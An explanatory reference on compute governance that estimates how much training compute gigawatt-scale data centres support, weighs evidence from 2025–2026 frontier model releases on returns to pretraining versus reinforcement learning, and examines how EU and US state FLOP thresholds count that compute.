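# How the results of gigawatt-scale training runs should change compute governance and AI safety planning

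## Background: training compute, pretraining returns and how much computation a gigawatt supports

Compute governance is the branch of AI policy that works through computing hardware. It covers who may buy advanced chips, who must report large clusters of them, and what duties fall on a developer whose model took more than a set amount of computation to train. Training compute is the total computation used in a training run, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which executes 3.12×10^14 FLOP per second, or about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week.

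A compute threshold applies legal requirements according to the total computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reports above 10^26. Both thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are generally more capable and therefore more dangerous. Data centres that draw about a gigawatt, enough to power a city the size of San Diego, now let developers test that assumption at a new scale. The thresholds measure something important if larger training runs keep producing better models, but if the gains shrink, lawmakers and safety teams may have tied their rules to the wrong measure or an incomplete one.

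### Pretraining, post-training, inference and scaling laws

A large language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network, split into fragments called tokens, and adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts each next token a little better. The error in those predictions is called the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that pretraining takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. The forward pass, which makes the prediction, takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out the adjustments, takes about four. A further term grows with the length of the text. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the company's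 Beam model was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens and uses 23.4 billion of its parameters for any one token. By the rule of thumb, its pretraining took roughly 6 × 23.4×10^9 × 23.8×10^12, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

Post-training covers what the developer does to the model after pretraining, including fine-tuning on worked examples, learning from human ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. In 2024 this stage used little compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at about 1% of pretraining compute and advised regulators to count pretraining alone. The highest figure they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14%. Their advice is now outdated. Reflection, for example, ran reinforcement learning for Beam on 10,500 NVIDIA GB300 chips for four weeks and generated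 more than 100 million attempts.

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. Inference already used more compute than training when Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which cites Amazon's cloud division as putting inference at 90% of its workload. Since then, the line between the two has blurred, because models also run inference during training, when they make attempts in reinforcement learning, and to write synthetic text for training later models. Developers also let finished models use more computation on hard questions to get better answers, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as widespread.

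A scaling law is a curve, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's loss to its training compute, data and parameters for a given architecture and training algorithm. It is usually a power law, L = L₀ + a·C^(−b), where C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and a and b are fitted constants. If b = 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss above the floor. Returns per FLOP therefore diminish steeply even when the scaling law holds perfectly. For that reason, "returns to pretraining" here means the capability gained for each *multiplication* of pretraining compute, and returns "hold" when the next tenfold increase adds about as much capability as the last one did.

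### Why regulators chose compute

Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on four properties, and rated none of the other inputs to an AI system (data, algorithms and skilled people) high on any of them.

The first is that large-scale computing is detectable. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a cluster of 20,000 chips drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and a gigawatt site is forty times that size. The research institute Epoch AI finds such sites from satellite images of cooling units, backup generators and substations, as its *Methodology* describes. The images show that a building exists and roughly how much power it can take, but not what the chips inside are doing, which Sastry and colleagues consider a serious limit.

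Compute is also excludable. A chip is a physical object, and while one developer uses it, another cannot. Algorithms and data sets, by contrast, can spread at almost no cost after a single leak or publication. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

The next property, quantifiability, has two senses. A regulator can count chips and multiply by their published speeds, which measures *hardware*, or ask how many operations went into training one model, which measures *training compute*. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the first, which supports rules about who owns or rents computing power, from the second, which sorts models for rules that may have nothing to do with hardware.

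Finally, the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. In early 2024, TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds, and NVIDIA held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. A government that wants to control the flow of chips therefore has few companies to monitor. Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this advantage is shrinking while the tools that would exploit it, such as meters built into chips, remain years from wide deployment. He adds that the EU, US and British regimes all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves.

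Another practical advantage of training compute, which Heim and Koessler stress, is that a developer can calculate it before the run begins, when there is no model to test yet. They acknowledge that compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They therefore propose using a compute threshold as a first filter to bring models to a regulator's attention, then testing those models to decide which safeguards they need.

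### From a gigawatt to a count of operations

The number of FLOP a training run can perform with a given amount of power depends on how many chips the power supports, how fast each chip is on paper, what fraction of that speed the run achieves in practice, and how long the run lasts.

The number of chips a gigawatt supports is uncertain because "a gigawatt" may mean the chips' share of the power or the whole site's. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis, in *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, allots 2.12 kilowatts to each GB300 chip, including the host processor, networking and a share of cooling, which gives about 470,000 chips per gigawatt. Epoch AI allows more for overhead. Its multipliers, worked out for the preceding GB200 generation, are 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for switches and other equipment, and 1.4 for cooling, lighting and electrical losses at peak, or 2.44 combined. Applied to the GB300's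 1,400 watts, they give 3.4 kilowatts per chip, or about 293,000 chips per gigawatt.

The chip's rated speed is more certain. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 GB300 chips at 360×10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 5×10^15 per chip. But NVIDIA's headline rates generally include the speedup from "sparsity", a technique that skips zeros and that most training does not use. Halving the figure to remove that speedup gives 2.5×10^15, the value SemiAnalysis also lists.

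Real runs reach only part of this. The fraction they reach, called model FLOP utilisation, is the number of operations the model's arithmetic strictly requires divided by the number the chips could have done in the same time. Chips lose time waiting for data from one another, and the loss tends to grow with the size of the cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises aiming above 40%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) measured 56%, but on only 128 chips. Reflection's figures for Beam's pretraining are far lower, at 21% in steady running and 18% amortised. A planning value of 35% is therefore an assumption, above Beam's figures and below the 40% rule of thumb. Public tests provide little evidence about clusters of half a million chips, since the largest entry in the November 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, had 10,240 GB300s.

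Ninety days is a reasonable convention for the length of a training run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, reports that GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train.

The total rate is 500,000 chips × 2.5×10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35, or about 4.4×10^20 FLOP per second. Over 90 days, that comes to 3.4×10^27 FLOP. The table shows how much this total changes under different assumptions.

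| Chips, arithmetic and utilisation | FLOP in 90 days | Time to pass 10^26 | Time to pass 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 chips, 16-bit, 35% | 3.4×10^27 | 2.6 days | 6 hours |
| 500,000 chips, 8-bit, 35% | 6.8×10^27 | 1.3 days | 3 hours |
| 500,000 chips, 16-bit, 18% | 1.7×10^27 | 5.1 days | 12 hours |
| 293,000 chips, 16-bit, 18% | 1.0×10^27 | 8.8 days | 21 hours |

The totals differ by a factor of nearly seven. That would matter a good deal for placing a particular model on a scaling curve, but it hardly matters for the existing legal thresholds, because even in the most pessimistic row the cluster passes 10^26 FLOP in its second week.

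Half a million chips is also a realistic number. According to *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt*, from the German hardware site Hardwareluxx, the Colossus 2 cluster now holds 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips. Each chip runs at 5×10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the cluster equals about 1.4 million of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, which matches the capacity Epoch AI projected for the site in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A developer may never give a whole site to one run for three months, because experiments, smaller runs and paying customers compete for the same chips. The 90-day totals are therefore closer to a ceiling than to a forecast.

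The second row needs explanation because a FLOP count doesn't reflect the precision of each operation. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which GB300 chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Training with 4-bit numbers is faster still. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) reports that 4-bit training raised the speed for a small, 8-billion-parameter model from 18,800 to 37,200 tokens per second per chip, but the final training loss was 2.11% higher. The model needs the same number of operations per token at either precision, so a developer who lowers the precision can perform more operations per day, though each contributes slightly less to training.

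The amount of computation a watt supports also changes. The performance of leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), partly because each generation of chips is faster. But from the GB200 to the GB300, NVIDIA raised the power per chip and improved 4-bit arithmetic and memory without increasing 16-bit or 8-bit speeds. A gigawatt of the newer chips therefore does more work only for developers who can use those improvements.

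### Three questions and four outcomes

When people say that scaling "still works" or "has hit a wall", they could be talking about any of three things. The narrowest is whether loss keeps falling along the fitted curve as pretraining grows, which a developer can check in its own training logs.

Loss is not enough to tell whether capability, meaning performance on tasks that people care about, keeps rising. Sastry and colleagues note that scaling laws predict the training objective well but individual tasks much less reliably, and that abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Some researchers attribute part of this suddenness to scoring that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer; others reply that a nearly correct answer is often useless in practice. Heim and Koessler also point to tasks on which larger models did worse, although performance on some of these recovered in still larger models.

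A better test score does not show which input caused the improvement, because a new model may differ from its predecessor in pretraining compute, data, architecture and reinforcement learning all at once. Isolating the effect of pretraining compute requires two models that differ only in that input and go through the same post-training. The question of which input caused a gain matters most for policy, because a threshold counts only one input. A model could be far stronger than the last one even while the returns to pretraining were collapsing, or it could disappoint its users even though loss fell exactly as predicted.

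The answers combine into four broad outcomes. The division is this reference's own, and the real course of events may mix them.

1. Pretraining keeps paying. A compute threshold then goes on sorting models in roughly the right order, and the difficulty is one of numbers, since Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030.
2. Post-training compute takes over as the main driver of progress. A threshold then has to count reinforcement learning and the generation of training data, or it will rank a heavily post-trained model below a weaker one.
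3. Better algorithms take over, and compute matters less. A fixed threshold then lets through ever more capable models, so it must fall over time or give way to tests of capability.
4. All returns fall and progress slows. The threshold can then stay where it is, or even rise if the models above it turn out to pose little danger, which is one of the reasons Heim and Koessler give for raising a line.

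Fading returns to pretraining are compatible with the last three, and only the third makes compute less important relative to something else. Beam shows how large the second could be. Its 10,500 chips could have executed about 6×10^25 FLOP in four weeks at full 16-bit speed. If they all ran throughout, reinforcement learning took more operations than the 3.3×10^24 FLOP of pretraining at any utilisation above roughly 5%. Reflection states that Beam's scores were still climbing with more reinforcement learning and showed no sign of a plateau. This is a developer's account of its own model, but if it is accurate, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips.

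Even the third outcome depends on compute, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Sastry and colleagues make this point in general terms. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will devote 35% of its compute to research experiments and another 20% to generating synthetic training data. If these guesses are anywhere near right, a government that controls access to chips can still influence the pace of progress after pretraining has stopped driving it.

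Fading returns to pretraining would weaken quantifiability in the second sense, a single figure for one model's training run, much more than in the first. They could also weaken detectability. MLPerf's newest round includes a post-training test, and Hardwareluxx reports that adding chips sped it up much less than it sped up the test built on the DeepSeek-V3 model. The site attributes this to limits on dividing the work or on communication between chips. Developers might then do better to run many medium-sized jobs at separate sites, and a regulator watching for one enormous run in one building could miss most of the computation that made the model capable.

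## What the large training runs of 2025 and 2026 showed

In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it had trained with a very large pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that many people in the field found it disappointing. Their reaction strengthened a suspicion, in the headlines since the previous autumn, that larger pretraining runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. GPT-5, released that summer, was a better model, though OpenAI had probably used less compute to train it.

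### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the cheaper place to spend

Each earlier GPT generation took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, so GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, though the exact numbers for both models are uncertain. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop when experiments are included, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

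Epoch's explanation compares the gains from extra compute in pretraining and post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. They then began using new reinforcement learning techniques to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If a developer uses 100 units for pretraining and 1 for post-training, tripling the first takes 200 extra units and tripling the second takes 2, so post-training gives at least the same gain for a hundredth of the extra compute. Epoch estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, so that $20 million of pretraining could replace $200 million. It describes this estimate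 as rough, based on limited data, and dependent on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch gives lack of time as the main reason it did not. Each attempt at a task costs more on a larger model, the methods needed a lot of experimentation, and Anthropic, the rival that develops the Claude models, was ahead on coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Repeating GPT-4's run at 100 times the size would have taken some 800,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for months. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a 10^27 FLOP run would have needed at least 200,000 of them. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve users and run experiments, and he thought that using about half of them for one run "would be pretty irresponsible".

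The shift toward post-training in 2025 does not imply that returns to pretraining had fallen. Developers had a limited number of chips, and an extra chip did more good in post-training. That advantage would shrink as post-training grew. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of pretraining's compute would match it in eight months, and tripling either would then take the same amount of compute. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It added that shortages of good text or of reinforcement learning tasks could make the forecast wrong, and that any return to the old trend might not last long.

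Chip budgets do less to explain GPT-4.5's weak reception. Josh You believes that OpenAI judged it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Similarly, according to Transformer, Elon Musk's company xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI observes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, although the largest runs were growing fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

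In 2025 a bigger training run was not enough by itself to put a company in the lead. This counts against any rule that ranks models by compute alone, but the evidence comes from comparisons between companies that differed in their data, methods and amount of reinforcement learning. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result, spending money in place of better algorithms. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-4.5 would have scored with GPT-5's post-training.

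OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but it seldom discloses the training figures needed to check Epoch's forecast directly. The closest public clue comes from Microsoft and concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. In the system card, which describes the model and its tests, Anthropic tracked progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic included internal benchmarks, so its scores do not match the ones Epoch publishes.

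Earlier Claude models had gained about 15.5 points a year. Anthropic refitted the trend, allowing the rate to change partway through. If the change comes at Claude Opus 4.5, the later rate is 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier one. If it comes at Opus 4.6, released two months before Mythos Preview, the later rate is 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times the earlier one. Anthropic's chart, read by eye, shows the score rising from about 153 to about 161 in those two months, a gain that would have taken half a year at the earlier rate. The 67.4-point rate implies a rise of about 11 points over the same period, and the mismatch shows that one new model gives a poor estimate of a slope. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

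Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, not to help from AI models. It withheld the details as sensitive, though it gave outside reviewers more. In that passage, it was addressing whether AI had begun to speed up AI development. The statement is nearly useless for judging the returns to pretraining, because "human research" could mean a better training method, the engineering that made a much larger run possible, or both.

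Outsiders have mostly guessed at the size of these runs. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected that the new generation, in which he included an OpenAI model code-named Spud, owed much to "scaling up and/or improving pretraining". He speculated that Anthropic had trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. He inferred the figure from Anthropic's total supply of compute, so it is a guess about how large a run the company could have done. A cluster of the kind described in the previous section, with half a million chips at 35% utilisation, would perform that many operations in about 26 days. Josh You had expected no new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, so the run came earlier than he expected if Greenblatt's guess is right.

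Even if the 10^27 figure is correct, it explains less of the jump in capability than it seems to. On the old trend, GPT-5 would already have been that size a year earlier. A run that only returned to the compute trend would not push capability above its own trend unless Anthropic's previous models had been well below the compute trend. They may have been, since leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier of models larger than the Opus line.

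The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, offers a partial check. Anthropic announced it nine days after Mythos Preview, and it returned to the earlier capability trend. If a general improvement in method that took little compute had produced the jump, some of the gain should have appeared in Opus 4.7 too. Its absence suggests that the size of the training run was responsible. But Anthropic may have settled Opus 4.7's training recipe before the new method was ready, in which case the comparison is uninformative. Mythos Preview is the best single piece of evidence in this period that a larger pretraining run still improves capabilities, but it falls well short of proof.

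### Muse Wonder, Prometheus and Colossus 2

Meta's Muse Wonder has a firmer connection to a gigawatt site. In February 2026, Meta (2026) said its Prometheus cluster would deliver a gigawatt once complete, with a special network layer joining several buildings in one region. By October, Meta had finished the first phase in New Albany, Ohio. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the site then held hundreds of thousands of GPUs, on the way to about a million, and that Meta had used it to train Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full.

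"Gigawatt-scale" thus describes the site, and in part its planned size. According to reports of the launch, Meta said where the training took place but not how many chips the run used, how long it lasted or how many FLOP it took. If Meta had used 200,000 chips for one run for 90 days at 35% utilisation, the run would have taken about 5×10^26 FLOP on H100s, or about 1.4×10^27 on GB200s. The true figure could be a tenth of either if Meta divided the cluster among many jobs.

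Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* lists the scores that accompanied the launch. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, Muse Wonder Full scored 56, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, both at 53. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 52. Muse Wonder Full led on legal work and on the Personal Superintelligence Index, which Meta built itself, but came behind Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on a health benchmark. Meta is catching up with the leaders, but whether that is a good or a poor result for Prometheus depends on how much compute the other companies used, which they, like Meta, do not publish.

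When Meta released the smaller Muse Spark in April, it set out to track how its models improve along three axes: pretraining, reinforcement learning and reasoning at the time of use. To test its new pretraining recipe, it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that the recipe reached the capability of its older Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Meta credited the gain to changes in architecture, optimisation and data selection. It called Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which it uses each generation to validate the last before training a larger one.

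*Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026) reports that Muse Wonder is larger than Muse Spark and more expensive to run, and that Meta has begun work on still larger models. How much larger Muse Wonder is remains unclear. Meta's decision to keep scaling up is mild evidence that its internal scaling curves look healthy. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *What is the ‘Muse Wonder’ model* that the model has "big model smell (which we quantified!)", slang for a breadth and sureness that users notice in models with a lot of pretraining. The post contains no numbers, and Meta's measurements of this quality would be more useful to outsiders than the whole table of benchmark scores. Meta attributes the release to work "across pretraining and reinforcement learning", without saying how much each contributed.

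Colossus 2, with its 550,000 chips, should be the other major test, but it has produced little evidence so far. It is unclear which models, if any, came from a run that used most of the site, and other companies may be using some of the chips. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) was selling $26 billion a year of GPU capacity to Anthropic and Google. The total does not show which sites the rented chips are at, but it does show that the size of a company's clusters is a poor predictor of the size of its own training runs.

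### Microsoft's MAI-Base-2

Microsoft has disclosed more than Meta about a much smaller run. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) reports that the company pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for any one token. The chips could have executed 1.3×10^26 FLOP at full 16-bit speed. They would have executed about 4.6×10^25 at 35% utilisation, about 2.4×10^25 at the 18% that Reflection reported for Beam, and about 9.2×10^25 at 35% with 8-bit arithmetic. All three estimates lie between the European and American thresholds. The run used about 3% of the chips that a gigawatt site could hold.

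MAI-Base-2 still took somewhere between 4 and 15 times as much compute as Microsoft's previous base model, MAI-Base-1. That model had 35 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.3×10^24 FLOP by the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

Microsoft reports that its new base model beat every open-weight model it tried in internal tests of code, question answering, science and mathematics. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*, the company says its pretraining was 4 to 12 times as efficient, measured in FLOP, as that of DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a Chinese open-weight model. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* cites a Business Insider report that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told a staff meeting that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol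 and had used a quarter of the compute.

Efficiency figures like these come from a scaling curve. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's report on its earlier model, describes "a scaling-focused framework" for choosing how to pretrain. The company trains baseline models of increasing size and fits a curve of the form L = L₀ + a·C^(−b) to their losses. If a new recipe reaches loss L′ with compute C′, the curve gives the compute C* that the baseline would have needed to reach the same loss, and the efficiency gain is C*/C′. The company uses a range of sizes to weed out tricks that help only small models.

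Because b is small, the conversion turns small differences in loss into large differences in compute. With b = 0.05, as in the earlier example, a fourfold efficiency gain corresponds to a remaining loss only about 7% lower, and a twelvefold gain to one about 12% lower. A 1% error in the remaining loss shifts the efficiency figure by roughly 22%. Different test texts could easily produce a range as wide as Microsoft's 4 to 12 times.

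More importantly, a more efficient recipe doesn't necessarily make the curve steeper. A recipe that is four times as efficient lowers the whole curve by reducing *a*, but the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute depends on *b* and on how close the loss already is to the floor L₀. Microsoft's efficiency claims could therefore all be true whether the returns to pretraining were holding or collapsing. The same caution applies to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), in which Magic, a start-up with far fewer chips, claims an even larger efficiency gain.

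Suleyman's remark supplies the clue about OpenAI. He also cited a figure of 12 times less computation than DeepSeek, which matches the claim for MAI-Base-2, so he was presumably talking about that model. If "a quarter of the compute" is literal, the base model of GPT-5.6 took between roughly 1×10^26 and 3.7×10^26 FLOP. Some estimates place Grok 4 near 10^26, and Epoch expected GPT-4.5 to have used slightly less compute than Grok 4. If these figures are right, OpenAI had gone back to pretraining at about GPT-4.5's scale or above, as Epoch predicted it would by GPT-6. But this inference has many steps, and it starts from a second-hand report of a remark by an executive with a product to promote. He may also have meant a ratio read off a scaling curve instead of a count of operations. His information about OpenAI may still be good, since Microsoft holds a licence to OpenAI's models and based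 the comparison on technical information it had about them.

In the keynote transcript *Microsoft Build 2026* (Microsoft AI, 2026), the speaker says without qualification that "the scaling laws are holding" and expects three more orders of magnitude of compute within a few years. The abstract of the technical report from the same month makes a narrower claim. It describes a long, "log-linear" improvement specifically for reinforcement learning, in which each multiplication of compute adds a similar amount of performance.

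NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Builds In-House 'Rocket' Training System* reported in November 2026 that Microsoft was training MAI-Base-2 with reinforcement learning, without distilling other companies' models, on a system designed to run for weeks or months across thousands of chips. Microsoft said that its model had passed Claude Opus 4.8 on an aggregate reasoning benchmark and would pass GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks. No outsider has verified this, and Microsoft did not specify whether the score came from MAI-Base-2. If it did, the October base model and the version trained some weeks later would be a rare pair with identical pretraining, so the difference between them would measure the effect of post-training alone.

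### Telling the causes apart

Such pairs are scarce because developers build products and have every reason to improve all the inputs at once between releases. Meta changed nearly everything between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Wonder, including the team.

Released models are also a biased sample of training runs. Developers may not release a model from a disappointing run, or may release it under a name that suggests a smaller advance. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. Judging the returns to larger runs by flagship models can therefore miss some failures and misclassify others.

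A controlled comparison would hold the recipe fixed and vary only the amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Developers would pretrain three base models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and measure their loss on the same unseen text. They would then give copies of each base model three different amounts of reinforcement learning and test all nine results on the same tasks. Before training the largest model, they would use the results from the two smaller ones to predict how it will perform, and record the prediction. The two smaller models would add only 11% to the compute needed to pretrain the largest.

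The grid matters because the two stages may interact. If reinforcement learning works better on a larger base, a big base model will look mediocre with little post-training and excellent with a lot. That is one way to reconcile GPT-4.5 with Mythos Preview, and a ladder of base models alone would not detect it. The four outcomes would then look different from one another:

| Result of the comparison | Outcome it supports |
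|---|---|
| Each tenfold step in pretraining adds about as much as the last, especially after heavy reinforcement learning | Pretraining keeps paying |
| Steps in pretraining add less and less, while steps in reinforcement learning go on adding | Post-training takes over |
| Both flatten under the old recipe, and a new recipe reaches higher scores with the same compute or less | Better algorithms take over |
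| Both flatten, and new recipes barely help | All returns fall |

Holding the recipe fixed is hard, mainly because the supply of text is limited. A 90-day run at 3.4×10^27 FLOP would push about 7,000 trillion tokens through a model with 80 billion active parameters, about 300 times as many as Reflection used for Beam. In practice, a developer would build a much larger model, repeat its text many times or add synthetic text, and each choice changes the recipe. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes a mild form of this problem. Microsoft's researchers compared mixtures of training data by using smaller models to predict results at the target size, and they cut down the data so that the small models would repeat text as often as the final run would. Without that correction, a ladder could show healthy returns up to the size at which fresh text ran out.

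The closest public result to a fixed-recipe test comes from Magic, which reports that it scaled one recipe tenfold and then clearly beat all public open base models at predicting text. The result covers only two sizes and relies on Magic's own measurements, so it cannot show whether the scaling curve is bending. Magic is also far from having a gigawatt of computing capacity.

Larger developers almost certainly have better evidence already, but they haven't published it. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the algorithm right before it commits to a large run, and Meta and Microsoft both describe using scaling ladders to check this. A regulator would learn more about the returns to pretraining from a table of base-model losses at four or five sizes, with the compute for each and the prediction made beforehand,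 than from any of the launches since GPT-4.5. Developers could publish such a table without revealing the training recipe.

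## The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP lines in European and American law

By the estimates above, pretraining Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 took more than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. Under the earlier planning assumptions, a run on a whole gigawatt site would pass both thresholds in under three days, so their exact values matter mainly for the next tier of models, which use a few per cent of such a site. Whether a law covers one of these models often depends on which computation the law counts.

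### Europe: a presumption above 10^25

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". According to the official text, the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

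A provider that crosses the line must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. The provider may contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, but must show from the model's capabilities that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, allows this only where a model "exceptionally" poses no such risk, which leaves little room for routine exemptions.

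The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. If better algorithms gave a model dangerous capabilities at 5×10^24 FLOP, the Commission could act without changing the threshold. But with no compute count to rely on, it would first have to learn of the model from benchmark results, the panel or the provider's voluntary disclosure.

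Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage of the Act that Heim and Koessler quote, the total includes compute for everything meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". By the earlier estimates, pretraining Reflection's Beam took about a third of the European line, and its reinforcement learning could have taken up to 6×10^25 FLOP with the chips at full speed. If the chips ran at about 11% of full speed during reinforcement learning, the combined total would reach 10^25 FLOP. At 18%, the figure from Beam's pretraining, it would be about 1.4×10^25. Beam would therefore probably be over the line under the recital, though it would be under if a regulator counted only pretraining.

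In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought the recital was too broad, although they acknowledged that post-training methods could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They argued that published scaling laws related performance only to pretraining compute, that fine-tuning added little to the total, and that many downstream developers fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to recount the compute each time. Reinforcement learning has since grown so much that the argument about fine-tuning's small share no longer holds, and Microsoft's log-linear curve for reinforcement learning weakens the argument about scaling laws. Recounting for each downstream developer is still a problem.

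The recital does not mention distillation. When a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, this looks like synthetic data generation, so the compute used to write the text should count toward the smaller model's total. The recital's wording leaves unclear whether any of the compute used to train the large model also counts.

### The American states: 10^26, including reinforcement learning

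The American threshold of 10^26 operations began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. Companies training or planning to train a model above that threshold had to tell the government, report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order set a separate threshold for owners of large computing clusters, measured in operations per second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. *AI at the Frontier* (Data Privacy + Security Insider, 2025) observes that he put nothing meaningful in its place.

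California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the 10^26 threshold. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's view that the three states "are beginning to create a de facto national framework".

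Because the states count reinforcement learning compute, MAI-Base-2 could become a frontier model in California after pretraining. If pretraining took 4.6×10^25 FLOP, another 45 days on the same 16,000 chips at the same utilisation would bring the total to 10^26. This is plausible because Microsoft built its reinforcement learning system to run for weeks or months, but nobody outside the company knows how many chips it is using or how efficiently.

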